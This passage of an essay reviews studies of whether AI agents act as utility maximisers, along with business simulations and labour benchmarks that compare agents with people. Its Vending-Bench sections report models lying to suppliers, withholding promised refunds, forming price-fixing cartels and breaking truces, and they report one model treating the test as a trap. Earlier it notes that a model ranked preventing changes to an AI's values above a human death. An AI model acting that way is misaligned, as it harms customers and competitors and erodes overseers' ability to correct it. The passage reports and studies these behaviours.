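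Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences became more consistent as the models became larger and more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of options formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its prizes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

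This is good evidence that the models' answers resemble those of an as-if maximiser. The researchers could also estimate the utilities from the models' internal activity, and did so more accurately for larger models. This shows that the models contain the relevant information, but not that they use it to calculate expected utilities.

The most widely quoted results are exchange rates, such as the finding that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers inferred this rate without offering the model exactly that trade. They fitted a curve, U(N) = a × ln(N) + b, to the utility of saving N people from each country, and calculated where the curves gave equal utilities. If a is 0.5 for both countries and one Japanese life has a utility 1.15 higher than one American life, the rate is exp(1.15/0.5), or about 10. If the gap is 0.8, the rate drops to about 5,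 so a fairly small change in the fitted utilities can halve the exchange rate.

### Changing the order, the wording and the task

Some models' answers depend on which option comes first. GPT-4o, for example, always chose the first option when the choice was between $3,000 and a car. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how it expresses indifference when forced to choose. It consistently chose the money when they raised the sum to $10,000 and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Averaging over both orders also made the utilities fit better. Their explanation seems reasonable for close calls, though it means a single answer may reveal very little about a model's preferences.

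Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities changed little when they reworded or translated the questions, or put them after unrelated programming text. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, ran a more realistic test by making the choice part of a writing task, such as a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video blog script. They first asked for comparisons between countries, such as which had the more interesting culture. About a fifth of the answers changed with the order of the options. They then tested whether one model, Llama-3.3-70B, significantly changed its pattern of choices. It did so in 3 of 30 tests when they reworded the question and in 22 of 60 when they changed the task. Chance alone would produce a significant change in about 1 in 20 tests.

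The researchers also fitted utilities to the choices five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, made among 50 outcomes. The overall ranking hardly changed between tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means identical. However, about 61% of outcomes changed position significantly between at least two tasks. In the typical comparison, the rate at which models traded money against a human life differed by a factor of about 1.9 between tasks. Claude ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions when it was writing a school essay, for two when it was writing a video script, and for none in the other tasks.

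These shifts don't necessarily mean that the model's own preferences changed. A model writing a Reddit post may be working out what its user or a typical Reddit writer would say, and Trhlik and colleagues did not distinguish between the two explanations. Some of the larger swings in their exchange rates may also come from dividing by a utility close to zero. Even so, predictions based on utilities measured with bare questions would have been wrong about some of the choices the model made while writing.

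In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) changed the outcomes instead of the setting. They built 100 ladders, each with seven versions of an outcome from least to most attractive. A ladder might run from a medicine that slightly eases a disease to one that cures it. They asked models to choose between each version and 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair. A model that values the cure more than the slight relief should choose the cure at least as often when both are compared with the same alternative. The percentages below show how often a model's choices passed this test across all seven versions.

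| Version of GPT-5.4 | Without reasoning first | With reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every version, but the largest was not the most consistent. This conflicts with the claim that consistency rises with size, although Mazeika and colleagues compared a much wider range of models, starting with very weak ones. Both findings could be right if consistency rises at first and then levels off. The ladder test is very strict, since one different answer out of 20 can be enough to fail it. Other AI models also wrote and checked the ladders. Even so, a failure rate of at least a quarter is high for agents with supposedly stable utilities.

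Models' estimates of what people would pay also seem to be inconsistent. If a person would pay $50 for a toaster and $30 for a kettle, she should pay about $20 to exchange the kettle for the toaster. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, checked relationships of this kind and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' estimates. These were judgments about other people's preferences, so they are weaker evidence about the models' own. But a shopping agent that relied on them could choose badly even if it maximised expected utility perfectly.

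### Preferences that don't motivate

If fitted utilities guided a model's behaviour, the model should work harder for outcomes it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices among policies and among lives saved in different groups. The utilities predicted about 94% of the choices left out of the fitting, so the first half of the test reproduced Mazeika and colleagues' result.

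They then had the models write essays, translations, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures. In each pair of prompts, both said that if the model's work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. One prompt offered an outcome the model ranked highly, and the other offered one it ranked low. A panel of AI judges compared the two pieces of work without seeing the offers. The researchers also changed the prompts in other ways to check that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges would notice.

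| Prompt | Compared with | How often its work won |
|---|---|---|
| Offers an outcome the model ranks highly | Offers an outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to make an effort | Doesn't urge it | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Offers to fund a harmful cause | Offers to fund nothing | 40.5% |

A win rate of 51.2% was no better than chance. A plain request for effort improved the models' work, so they could have done better. Perhaps they didn't believe in the sponsor, or their training taught them to work equally well whoever benefits. In either case, the questionnaire ranking didn't predict their effort.

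Utilities may still describe a narrower kind of choice. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports tests in which models chose actions with uncertain results in specific tasks. Utilities inferred from those choices described the models' later actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did. So watching an agent in similar tasks is probably a better way to predict how it will act than asking what it wants.

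### Does a model do its best?

An agent may also fail to pursue a goal that it has plainly been given. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's abilities to achieve a given goal. Their measure is

goal-directedness = (actual result – random result) / (result at full ability – random result)

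A score of 1 means that the model does as well as its abilities allow, even if those abilities are poor. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. Random choices give an average height of 15 cm. If a model measures well enough to average 17 cm but averages only 16.5 cm, it gains 1.5 of a possible 2 cm over random choice, so it scores 1.5/2 = 0.75.

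The researchers estimated each model's abilities by testing the parts of a task separately. They gave eight models tasks that involved measuring blocks, planning two towers of similar height, building them, or all three, and ran each test 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Each measurement had a typical error of 10%, so a careful agent would measure a block several times. The models did this when the task was only to estimate a height, but took significantly fewer measurements when that was the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't. One of its readings was 11.32 cm, although no block in the test was taller than 10 cm.

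Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the models ranked in much the same order from task to task. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but did not eliminate the shortfall. This could plausibly still be consistent with utility maximisation if the models were also trying to finish quickly, and Everitt and colleagues accept that training may have taught them to keep their work short. In that case, the goal in the prompt would be only part of what such an agent maximises.

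These models date from early 2025 or before. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a later test of an agent under controlled changes to its environment. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with tasks where it had to achieve one thing to achieve another. But irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. So it pursued the goal to some extent, but less single-mindedly than a maximiser would.

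### Random and systematic errors

A maximiser with the wrong goal should keep making the same kind of mistake. Hägele and colleagues therefore split a model's error into a systematic part, called bias, and a random part, called variance:

error = bias² + variance

They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose an agent tries the same repair many times and its program passes a test in 80% of attempts. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the mean squared error is 0.2, the squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04 and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The incoherence is 0.16/0.2, or 80%. If the program passed in only 20% of attempts, the variance would still be 0.16, but the error would be 0.8 and the incoherence 20%.

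The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Errors became more random as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer tasks are often harder, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Both had similar accuracy, but the longer attempts were clearly more incoherent.

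Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were as random as those of smaller models or more so, though this trend was noisy. The way incoherence is measured may explain some of this. In the software repair example, incoherence equals the pass rate, so an agent can look more incoherent because it fails less often. This can't explain the result for long and short attempts, where accuracy hardly differed.

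In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their systematic error fell much faster than their random error, meaning they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

Averaging several attempts reduces the random part of the error. Averaging four independent attempts at the repair would cut the variance from 0.16 to 0.04 but leave the squared bias at 0.04, so the incoherence would drop from 80% to 50%. Averaging works for exam questions, but an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file can't average that action with three others.

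Random errors are compatible with the noisy utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, but they are harder to reconcile with an agent that pursues one stable goal throughout a long task. Newer models may make fewer errors, but a lower error rate alone wouldn't show whether the remaining errors are systematic or random.

### Utilities that depend on the context

A utility function with two inputs, u(outcome, context), could account for these results because it lets the value of an outcome depend on the situation. This resembles shard theory, an account of how training might produce many separate motives that different situations activate. It also fits Trhlik and colleagues' description of a family of stances rather than one fixed set of preferences.

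Training can produce such an agent because reward depends on what the agent does in training, not on why it does it. Imagine two delivery robots that have learned to travel from a depot over a bridge to a hospital. The first robot's goal is always to reach the hospital. The second robot's goal is to reach the bridge, and only once it is there does its goal become reaching the hospital. Both take the same route and earn the same reward. If the bridge closes, the first robot looks for another route, while the second may wait at the barrier.

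Supporters also argue that context-dependent utilities far outnumber fixed ones. There are six ways to rank three outcomes without ties. If an agent can rank them differently in each of ten contexts, there are 6¹⁰ (about 60 million) combinations, and only six of them use the same ranking in every context. Hägele and colleagues similarly argue that optimisers of a fixed goal make up a vanishingly small part of all dynamical systems.

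Training pushes networks towards rules that work in many cases, and a stable goal could be one of them. Counting shows only that stable goals won't arise by accident, and developers don't pick networks at random. If the same reasoning applied to trained networks, they would almost never learn to add correctly, since there are vastly more ways to get sums wrong.

A utility function that can change with every context can fit any behaviour, as can a function that assigns 1 to whatever an agent does. The proposal is informative only if the contexts are few and specified in advance. Trhlik and colleagues' results partly meet this condition. In their country comparisons, each of the five models shifted, relative to its own average, towards poorer countries when writing a video script and towards richer ones when answering a bare question. Someone who knew the task could therefore have predicted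 the direction of the shift.

A money pump could in principle exploit an agent like this. If the agent values something at $100 in one kind of task and $190 in another, a dealer could buy it at the lower price and sell it back at the higher one. But the dealer would need to control which kind of task the agent was doing, and the agent would have to trade according to those values. Zhou and Ackerman's results give some reason to doubt that it would.

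### What this means for the small-world argument

Naudé's claim that expected utility theory limits AI best fits planning agents such as MuZero, which do search for the highest expected reward. Their main successes have come in games and simulations, as he would predict. This supports his claim only weakly, since researchers also chose those settings because reward is easy to measure there.

His claim fits language-model agents much less well. Once trained, such an agent doesn't need a list of states, a prior or a table of utilities to choose its next step. If it does badly at an unfamiliar task, the cause may be a lack of relevant training, a random mistake in a long series of actions or a failure to use abilities it has. None of these problems follows from the limits of Savage's theory, and a language model could have all of them without being a utility maximiser.

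Such an agent can still use expected utility as a tool. When asked about the umbrella, it can list the states, probabilities and utilities, calculate each option's expected utility and recommend the better one. It is then an explicit maximiser for one small part of its work, much as Savage thought people were.

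## How do AI agents do when told to maximise profit in a business?

A language-model agent has no built-in utility function, but its user can tell it to maximise a number. Since 2025 researchers have given agents money, tools and an instruction to make as much profit as they can, first in simulated businesses and then in real ones. Two models beat a beginner in the earliest of these tests. In a longer and more detailed test, the best agents earned about a quarter as much as beginners. Fifteen real businesses that agents thought up themselves have all lost money so far.

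### A vending machine and $500

Andon Labs, a company in San Francisco, tests how well AI agents run a business. Its founders described their first test in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). The agent starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2 to keep a vending machine on its site. It must find wholesalers with a search engine, order stock by email, set prices and collect the cash. Another AI model writes the wholesalers' replies, and a helper program does the physical jobs, such as filling the machine. A run lasts 2,000 messages, but ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of its history, so it has to keep notes. Its score is its cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock.

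A formula simulates the customers. Each product has a reference price, a usual number of sales at that price, and an elasticity, which sets how strongly sales respond to price. Suppose a drink costs the agent $1 and sells 10 a day at its reference price of $2, with an elasticity of 1.5. If the agent raises the price by 10%, sales fall by 15% to an average of 8.5 a day, and daily profit rises from $10 to $10.20. With a 20% increase, sales fall by 30% and profit drops to $9.80. The weather, the season and the day of the week also affect sales. An explicit maximiser that knew these numbers could calculate the best price. The designers know them, so the machine is a small world for them, but the agent has to learn how it works by trading.

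One person with no knowledge of the task also played for five hours, using the same tools through a chat window. Each model had five runs.

| | Average final worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

o3-mini's lead over the person probably reflects a longer run. The person got through 67 simulated days and gained $344, or about $5.13 a day. o3-mini gained $407 on average but kept selling for 86 days before it stopped, so it made at most $4.73 a day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead is too big to explain in this way, though one beginner is a weak standard for human performance.

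All the models had runs that went badly wrong, often after a trivial mistake. In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent tried to fill the vending machine on the morning a delivery was due, before the goods had arrived. A person would probably have checked again that afternoon, but the agent searched for a support team that didn't exist and announced that the business had closed. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it wrote to the FBI to report a crime. In its worst run, o3-mini made the same mistake about a delivery, then spent about 1,300 messages typing out commands as ordinary text instead of running them. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money for goods that had in fact arrived, and gave him one second to pay $30,926.50.

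Backlund and Petersson doubt that the agents failed simply because they ran out of memory. On average, Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its history had filled the available space, and across the models there was almost no correlation between when the space filled and when sales stopped. GPT-4o mini did worse when they gave it more memory. Its sales also didn't increase when they removed the daily fee, because it often just waited for the next day.

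### A full year with dishonest suppliers

Andon Labs has since replaced that version with *Vending-Bench 2*, in which the agent again starts with $500 but runs the machine for a simulated year and is scored only on its final bank balance. Some suppliers overcharge or try to switch the goods, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders than before.

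The table combines the September 2026 leaderboard with three results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average final balance | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 17% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |

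Andon Labs calculated the $63,000 in the last column as an estimate of what a good strategy could earn in a year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, attributes it to a "strong human strategy", which makes it sound like a human score, but no person ran the machine to produce it. The models clearly have room to improve, although the table doesn't show whether people would do better.

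The best agents keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices from suppliers, either by haggling or by looking elsewhere. Newer models don't always earn more. Claude Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, and the still newer Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Fable 5.2 recognised the test and recalled from the original paper that every product had an elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. That knowledge should have helped, but the agent treated failed suppliers and customer complaints as traps set by the examiners, and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Its score may therefore be a poor guide to how it would run a business it believed was real.

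### Beginners against agents in an online shop

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) provides a better human comparison. It simulates an online shop using the records of 98,843 products on 1688, a Chinese wholesale marketplace, including how demand for each product changed from June 2025 to May 2026. The shopkeeper starts with 2,000 yuan in cash and a 1,000 yuan deposit, and can offer up to 50 products at a time. Twice a day for 365 simulated days, the shopkeeper can read a market report, search the catalogue, change prices, and add or remove products.

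The shop holds no stock. It pays a supplier as soon as a customer orders and receives the customer's money days later, so a sudden rush of orders can use up its cash. Refunds, fines and bad reviews also arrive late, so the shopkeeper has to work out which earlier decision caused them. A drop in the store's rating from 3.9 to 3.2 cuts demand for everything it sells by 65%. Doing nothing is also costly, because a new listing takes 14 days to become fully visible to customers and then loses half of that visibility over about the next 88 days.

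Shi and colleagues ran eight models three times in each of two harnesses, for a total of 48 runs. One harness, ReAct, is a minimal loop that lets the model use the shop's tools. The other, Hermes, adds memory, planning, code and a way to save useful procedures. Three people who had never run an online shop each completed a simulated year over five days. A simple program served as another baseline. It dropped products that had supplier problems or hadn't sold for a week, and replaced them with others from the market report.

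| Shopkeeper | Average final assets (yuan) | Orders | Profit margin | Uses of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 217,610 | 9,442 | 35.3% | 8,311 |
| Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes | 59,460 | 1,929 | 46.9% | 1,366 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Hermes | 52,930 | 3,251 | 40.2% | 4,831 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in ReAct | 40,890 | 996 | 51.3% | 7,257 |
| Simple program | 24,480 | 1,605 | 40.3% | 3,236 |

The best combination of model and harness, Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes, finished with 27.3% of the human average, but its results varied a lot from run to run. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Qwen3.7-Max on average across the two harnesses. The human average comes from only three people, who used a dashboard that the agents didn't have. But the gap is so wide that these factors probably don't account for all of it.

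The people won by selling much more. They had a lower profit margin than most of the agents and paid more in fines than any of them, but they handled almost five times as many orders as Qwen3.7-Max. When cash was short they bought cheap products. As they earned more they tried more expensive ones, and went back to cheap, fast-selling goods when those did poorly. They also followed seasonal demand more closely than the agents. By December their typical product was in greater demand than 80% of the catalogue.

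Six of the 16 combinations of model and harness earned less than the simple program. This fits Gigerenzer's view that a rule of thumb can beat more elaborate reasoning, though the human results show that a rule that never adapts misses a lot of profit.

Shi and colleagues studied records of the agents' decisions and suggest that the gap arose because some agents gradually stopped working and others kept working on a bad strategy. In its least active 30 days, Qwen3.7-Max in ReAct acted at only 11% of opportunities, while the people acted at every opportunity even in their least active 30 days. Qwen also spent a growing share of its effort checking for supplier problems instead of looking for new products. In one run, Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that its shop could not recover. It then did nothing at 355 of the remaining 523 opportunities, although it could still have added products or changed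 prices.

A single false belief can ruin an agent's year. Each product in the shop attracted its own customers, but in one run Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that removing weak products would send their customers to the remaining ones. It kept cutting, and the shop shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. In another run, Qwen3.7-Max wrongly remembered day 285 as the end of the test and stopped filling empty places with 83 days to go. It noticed the error only when the shop was still open after that date.

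Models released since then might do better. GPT-6 Astra earned about 61% more than GPT-5.6 Sol in Vending-Bench 2. If it improved on GPT-5.6 Sol's Hermes result by the same proportion, it would finish with about 85,000 yuan, still less than 40% of the human average.

### Real customers

Andon Labs and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first tested an AI agent in a real business in Project Vend. The agent, named Claudius, ran a vending machine at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters and sold custom merchandise and engraved tungsten cubes. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the machine lost money at first. Anthropic's staff talked Claudius into steep discounts, and it once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

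By August 2025 the project had grown to seven machines in the offices of several companies, most of them in or close to the AI industry, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents chose the products, prices and suppliers, and customers could send them requests on Slack. When an agent asked, people at Andon Labs could place orders or restock the machine for a fee.

In 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. It gave an agent named Luna, which runs on a Claude model, $100,000, a credit card and responsibility for two human employees. The founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, so the budget would cover about 13 months' rent if Luna spent nothing on wages or stock. If the shop keeps half the price of everything it sells, it needs sales of $15,000 a month to pay the rent alone. The founders told Observer that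 they are running the shop to find out what Luna can't handle, not to make a profit.

Luna's owners had already chosen a shop, a street and a budget. Agents in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* have much more to decide, because they have to think of a business themselves and then run it in the real world. They have set up companies that offer same-day funeral programmes, next-day translations and messages from Santa Claus, among other things. All 15 businesses listed have lost money, between $18 and $503 each and $2,742 in total. They have made 12 sales between them, and ten have sold nothing. This is a poor start, although many new businesses lose money at first and Andon Labs lists no human founders with the same budget for comparison.

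Real customers can do things that the original simulation left out, such as asking for a tungsten cube or repeatedly pleading for a discount to see what will happen. Andon Labs used what it learned from its real machines when it added difficult suppliers and refund demands to Vending-Bench 2. In the simulation, though, the agent doesn't have to find customers. At the reference price, a product sells its usual amount whether or not anybody has heard of the machine, while an agent that starts a funeral-programme company has to find people who need programmes and persuade them to trust a new website.

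### What a bank balance leaves out

An agent can earn a lot of money in ways its owner would object to. Inc. reported that Claude Opus 4.6, at its release, finished its year in Vending-Bench 2 with about $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Gemini 3 Pro. It earned some of this by cheating. According to the unofficial site Claude World, the agent got a 40% price cut after telling a supplier that it bought "exclusively" from them, although it had also ordered from competitors. It also offered customers refunds and then withheld them. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes how the agent decided that "every dollar matters" and kept the money a customer had paid for an expired Snickers bar.

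Opus 4.6 fixed prices in Vending-Bench Arena, a separate version of the test where several agents run vending machines at the same location. It organised a cartel and agreed with a rival to charge $3 for bottled water. When another competitor ran out of Kit Kats, Opus 4.6 raised its own price for them by 75%.

Vending-Bench 2 tells agents that only their bank balance at the end of the year will count, so a refund can only lower the score. Suppose a lie saves a shop $200, but there is a 5% chance that the supplier finds out and stops dealing with the shop, which would cost it $6,000. The expected loss is $300, so even an owner with no moral objection to lying would be $100 better off, on average, telling the truth. If the supplier in a simulation can never find out, the agent gains the full $200. A choice can therefore be right in a simulation but wrong in a real business, as with the betting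 kiosk whose program ignored the café's prices.

Later Claude models varied in their conduct under the same instruction. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier models and earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that deceptive negotiation returned with Fable 5, and that cartels formed in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 noted that price-fixing might break American competition law but later moved towards it anyway. It also broke 11 truces with its rivals. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it still lied to suppliers. In one run, it told a new supplier that its old supplier's prices were about 21% lower than they really were.

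Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the true figure was in the text in front of the model, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. By that standard, GPT-6 Astra, which has the highest score, never lied. So a model doesn't need to cheat to do well in this test. The instruction to maximise profit therefore can't be the only cause of the cheating, and what each model learned in training must matter too.

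An agent can also make a large profit while being weak at some business skills. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models run a simulated shop for a year and scored them on six abilities as well as their final assets. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, about 14 times its starting money, but ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. Four models went bankrupt in some of their runs, in two cases by day 17, before any of the shop's income had arrived.

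### Bad planning, bad models and bad objectives

These failures have different causes and need different remedies. An agent that gives up on a shop it could still save has a planning problem. Reminders and better notes may help, and models earned 53% more on average in Hermes than in ReAct. But GPT-5.6 Sol stayed active almost all year in ReAct and still finished with only 19% of the human average. Agents also make random errors over long tasks, and more activity doesn't fix those.

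Opus 4.8 had a poor model of its business when it cut its range to three products, and working harder would only have emptied the shop sooner. It could have found the mistake by putting some products back and watching whether sales of the others fell. The designers of MerchantBench fixed every rule beforehand, and beginners with access to the same information did far better than the agents, so the openness of the real world can't be the reason the agents fell short. Their results therefore don't support Naudé's view that AI can't cope outside small worlds. The businesses that agents invented themselves are a closer test of his view, because an agent has to predict demand for something it has never sold, and nobody has written a formula for that demand. It is too early to tell whether those businesses failed for this reason or because the agents were bad at marketing.

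An agent with a badly chosen objective can plan well, understand the business and still do harm. One way to check whether the objective is at fault is to change the score, for example by deducting $50 for every refund the agent promises but doesn't pay. If the agent then starts paying refunds, the old objective was at least part of the problem. But the owner can only penalise misconduct she has thought of. She might forbid lies and cartels but miss other things GPT-6 Sol did, such as keeping goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for and continuing to sell stock it had promised to withdraw.

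## How do AI agents compare with people on varied work and in unfamiliar environments?

Agents that trail beginners at running a shop might do better at other kinds of work. In 2026 AI agents matched professionals at self-contained office tasks, but produced acceptable work for only about one in six freelance projects. With suitable software around it, one model learned unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people do. The best agent in a simulated laboratory failed at most of the experiments it tried with a robot arm. If Naudé is right, agents should do worse the more open a task is. Openness explains some of these results, but less than one might expect.

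### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of the broadest comparisons between AI agents and human workers. The index (RLI) consists of 240 completed freelance projects from the online marketplace Upwork. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few large ones raised the averages to 28.9 hours and about $630.

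The agent receives the client's brief and files and works alone until it delivers something. Human judges then compare the two deliverables. The agent passes if its work meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's does, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects it passes is its automation rate.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects passed, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
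| Manus (best agent in October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 (mid-2026) | 15.8% | about 38 |

Some reports give Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the testers could evaluate only 218 of the 240 projects before the American government restricted access to the model. Fable 5 passed 35 of those 218, which gives 16.1%. If it had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%. Scale Labs gives 15.8%, as does the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The two organisations built the index together, so 15.8% is the figure to use. No later score on Scale Labs' leaderboard is higher, but the leaderboard has no results for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which may do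 better.

The rise from 2.5% reflects changes in the test setup as well as better models. In the first tests, agents had an hour per project and little suitable software. They now have up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a budget of $50 per project ($150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run). A second agent criticises the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revises it. The Center for AI Safety found this useful because agents tend to overrate their own work.

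Even Fable 5's work often looks better than it is. Its ring was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model of the room was misshapen and had no textures. An AI judge has trouble catching such problems because it has to open the 3D file and look around. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%.

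A person's score is harder to estimate, because the index compares each agent with the professional who did the job, and a second professional wouldn't pass every time either. If judges compared the work of two equally good architects, called a quarter of the pairs equal and split the rest evenly, each architect would be rated at least as good as the other 62.5% of the time. So the human score to compare with 15.8% is probably well below 100%, though the gap would still be large.

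The judges may also be less reliable than their 94.4% agreement rate, reported by Scale Labs, suggests. When nearly every project fails, judges can agree often without being good at recognising the few that should pass. Two judges who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. On its *Remote Labor Index* page, Epoch AI rates the benchmark "Not enough info", neither endorsing it nor calling it flawed.

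The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. It leaves out physical labour, jobs such as tutoring that involve talking to the client, and jobs such as search-engine optimisation whose results take months to appear.

### Why do agents do so much better at office tasks?

Results on GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, are very different. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each of 44 occupations. The tasks include preparing a price quote for a medical equipment company and answering a question about a government savings plan. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's, and can prefer one even if neither is acceptable. By February 2026, they preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work 60% of the time and the professional's 26% of the time, and rated the two equal 14% of the time.

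In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both benchmarks and APEX-Agents, a set of tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | RLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical output | Office documents | Text answers | Designs, video, audio, 3D models |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Files supplied | Only those needed | Many irrelevant ones | Only those needed |
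| Judge | Human experts | An AI with a checklist | Human experts |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% (wins and ties) | 30% | 4% |

GDPval and RLI both provide everything the worker needs and neither allows questions, so the openness of the tasks can't explain the gap between them. Brand and Burnham attribute the gap to the longer projects in RLI and to AI models' general weakness at work that isn't text. The second explanation has held up better. When the Center for AI Safety later grouped RLI projects by how long they had taken a person, models did no worse on the long ones. They could finish some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours, but failed at some jobs that are quick for a person, such as writing down music by ear.

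Some of the difference between the agents and the professionals may also come from the software they use. Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on the agents' Linux computers, so the agents have to use less capable substitutes. A freelancer would also struggle with unfamiliar programs.

APEX-Agents is closer to ordinary office work in one respect, because the agent has to find the relevant documents among duplicates and other clients' files. This may partly explain why scores are so much lower than on GDPval, even though the tasks are shorter. But the designers also revised the tasks to make them harder for AI models, so it's unclear how much of the difficulty comes from having to find the right documents.

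Parity on GDPval is therefore a real but narrow achievement. The brief doesn't change during a task, and the worker doesn't need to know the firm's history or its other commitments. About 5% of the tasks ask for forecasts or plans for a period that is now over, so a model with web access can look up what happened. Brand and Burnham conclude that AI with high scores on these benchmarks would change how people do their jobs, because they would delegate and check more, but that such scores would not show that AI could take over whole jobs.

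### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, summarises each model by its time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes half the time. METR gives the model tasks of many lengths, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(–b × (log₂ h – log₂ t)))

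where t is the human time for a task, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and b is 0.7, the model completes 50% of 16-hour tasks, 80% of 4-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

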